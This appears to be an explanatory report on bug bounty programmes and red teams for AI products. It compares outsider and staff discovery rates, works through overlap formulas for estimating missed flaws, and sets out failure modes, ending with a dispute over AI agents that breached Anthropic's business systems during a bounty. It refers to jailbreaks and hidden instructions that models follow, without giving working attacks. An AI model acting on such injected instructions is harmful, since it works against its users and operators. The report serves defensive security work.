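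Maillart and colleagues conclude that outsiders are "complements", meaning that each researcher's work adds to the others' instead of replacing it. They recommend recruiting people who are new to a programme and directing attention to major software updates, perhaps with temporary bonuses. OpenAI's campaigns for new features closely follow the second recommendation. Its loyalty tiers fit the first less easily, because they spend extra money on keeping researchers who have already done well. The tiers may still be worthwhile if experienced researchers write better reports or find more serious flaws, which the study's count of flaws would not measure.

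A later study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), directly compares reports from outsiders and staff about Chromium (the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser) and Mozilla's Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of 25,358 valid Chromium reports and 30% of 6,066 Firefox reports. Outsiders and staff tended to find different types of flaw, which is the strongest argument for having both.

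The flaws that attackers exploited differed from those that either group found. Atefi and colleagues therefore recommend rewards that steer bounty hunters towards the types of flaw attackers are likely to exploit. They argue that the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before staff repaired it. Even a report of a severe flaw is therefore worth little if staff would soon have found the flaw themselves.

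Both studies concern ordinary software. The case for variety should also apply to AI products, since people probably differ at least as much in how they talk to a chatbot as in how they test a browser. The rates of decline may not apply, because a new model can suddenly change an AI product's behaviour and give researchers something new to test.

### Estimating what both groups missed

The overlap method that biologists use to count animals can estimate how many flaws staff and outsiders have both missed, but only roughly. Suppose staff find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. These numbers are invented. The estimated total is:

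40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The two groups have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, so another 60 remain. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends a version of the formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

(41 × 31 ÷ 11) − 1 ≈ 115

The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws triage staff count as shared. If they count only five, the simple formula gives 240. If they merge more reports and count 15, it gives 80. The estimate is therefore unreliable if a company can't decide when two jailbreaks are duplicates.

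The method also assumes that every flaw is equally likely to turn up. In practice, both groups find the easy ones. The following invented product produces exactly the same three counts, but contains far more flaws:

| | In the product | Found by staff | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard flaws | 450 | 25 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 470 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

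Nine of the ten shared flaws are easy to find. They make the two searches look thorough, so the formula gives a total of 120 flaws when the true total is 470, and 60 appear to remain when 410 do. Separate estimates for easy and hard flaws would help, although the estimate for hard ones would rest on a single shared finding.

Repairs cause the opposite error. If staff fix a flaw before outsiders start looking, it can't appear on both lists, and the low overlap makes the estimate too high. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to avoid this, which is to leave one team's findings unrepaired until another team has searched the same code. A company could do that before release, but leaving a serious flaw in a live product would be irresponsible. The estimate is also less useful if developers change the code quickly and add new flaws. Another method is to plant flaws and see what share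 testers find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

Geer also describes a method that removes what the first search finds, which suits a company that repairs flaws as it goes. Suppose two bounty campaigns involve equal effort, the first finds 40 flaws, and the second finds 30 after the company has fixed those 40. If every flaw has the same chance of discovery in each campaign, the original total is:

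40² ÷ (40 − 30) = 160

About 90 would remain after both campaigns. But Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that effort usually falls after a launch. If the second campaign finds only 20 flaws because researchers have lost interest, the formula gives a total of 80, and the product looks safer than it is.

A group can also miss, by chance, flaws that it is capable of finding. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had AI models search for software vulnerabilities twice. The number of flaws that both runs found, divided by the number that either run found, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. At 0.35, two runs that found equal numbers of flaws would together have found about 77% of everything that model could find, according to the overlap formula. The formula leaves out flaws that the model would never find in any number of runs. It also leaves out flaws that two similar teams of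 people would never find, so a low estimate from such teams is not very reassuring.

Published accounts of AI bounties and red teams from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic give totals for one group or the other, but not the number of flaws that both found. Another AI developer may publish that number, but no clear example has emerged. NVIDIA's collisions at Pwn2Own are a partial substitute, but its full list of internal findings isn't available.

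Browser makers show that more openness is possible. Chromium and Firefox have public issue trackers, which allowed Atefi and colleagues to separate staff from outsiders and identify duplicate reports. Two or more people independently reported between 4% and 12% of flaws, depending on the browser and the type of release. An AI developer could publish similar counts without revealing how any attack works.

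### How the arrangement fails

A bounty can't fully replace a company's own testing, though it may seem cheaper because the company doesn't have to employ the outsiders and pays nothing when they fail. Outsiders mostly test what the public already uses. In Atefi and colleagues' data, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable versions of Chromium, and only 198 did so in development versions. A bounty is therefore likely to find many flaws after customers have faced the risk. Outsiders also can't usually test unreleased models, training systems or a company's ability to detect an intruder.

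Findings may also stop at the product team. The team may close a report after adding a filter that blocks one hidden instruction, even though the model would still follow a similar instruction in another product. The people who train the model may work for a different company and never see the report. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* recommends measuring where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them. Its system connects flaws to code and service owners, which works well for a faulty login page, but behaviour that a model learnt in training may have no obvious owner. Anthropic avoided this problem with its classifiers by building a new version to address two classes of attack that testing had revealed.

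Bounty reports can also take up a red team's time. If a report takes two hours to check, 80 reports a month would occupy one tester full time. With growth like HackerOne's 130% in a year, the same programme would soon need more than two testers. Red teamers are good at judging difficult reports, so managers may be tempted to give them every report, which postpones planned exercises. Brockman calls producing more findings that people have to validate an "anti-goal". During its sprint, OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it could identify duplicates better.

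A sprint can create a similar problem for everyone else. OpenAI gave its sprint priority over everything except critical business operations, and the playbook advises companies to pause less important projects. That can clear a backlog, but a company can't keep treating security as an emergency. Someone has to maintain the regression tests and answer new reports after the other engineers return to their usual work.

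Issues that a company already knows about cause disputes even when both parties are honest. Google's 2023 rules, for example, exclude such issues. A researcher who spends weeks on a report and then hears that the red team found the flaw first cannot check whether that is true. This happens more often as internal testing improves. Slow repairs also make it more common, because outsiders have longer to find the same flaw. Chromium took an average of 81 days to repair flaws in its stable releases, and Firefox took 74.

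When an outside researcher reports a flaw the company already knows about, the company could share the date and a short description of its earlier internal report, or pay a reduced reward, as Pwn2Own does for collisions. A reduced reward means paying for information the company already has, but the duplicate report shows that someone outside can find the flaw, which is a good reason to fix it sooner.

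Outsiders and companies can also disagree about how far a test should go. In October 2026, Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bounty programme that it had broken into some of the company's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents that found a way in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary information and internal messages, but not source code or model weights. The flaws were conventional ones in products Anthropic had bought, and a red team concentrating on Claude could easily overlook them.

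Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

A bounty programme could require outsiders to keep a detailed log, as Google's red team does, and to stop and ask for permission once they have proved they can get in. OpenAI has announced a partnership with Cathedral, whose researchers work alongside OpenAI's staff, so OpenAI can settle such rules before testing starts.
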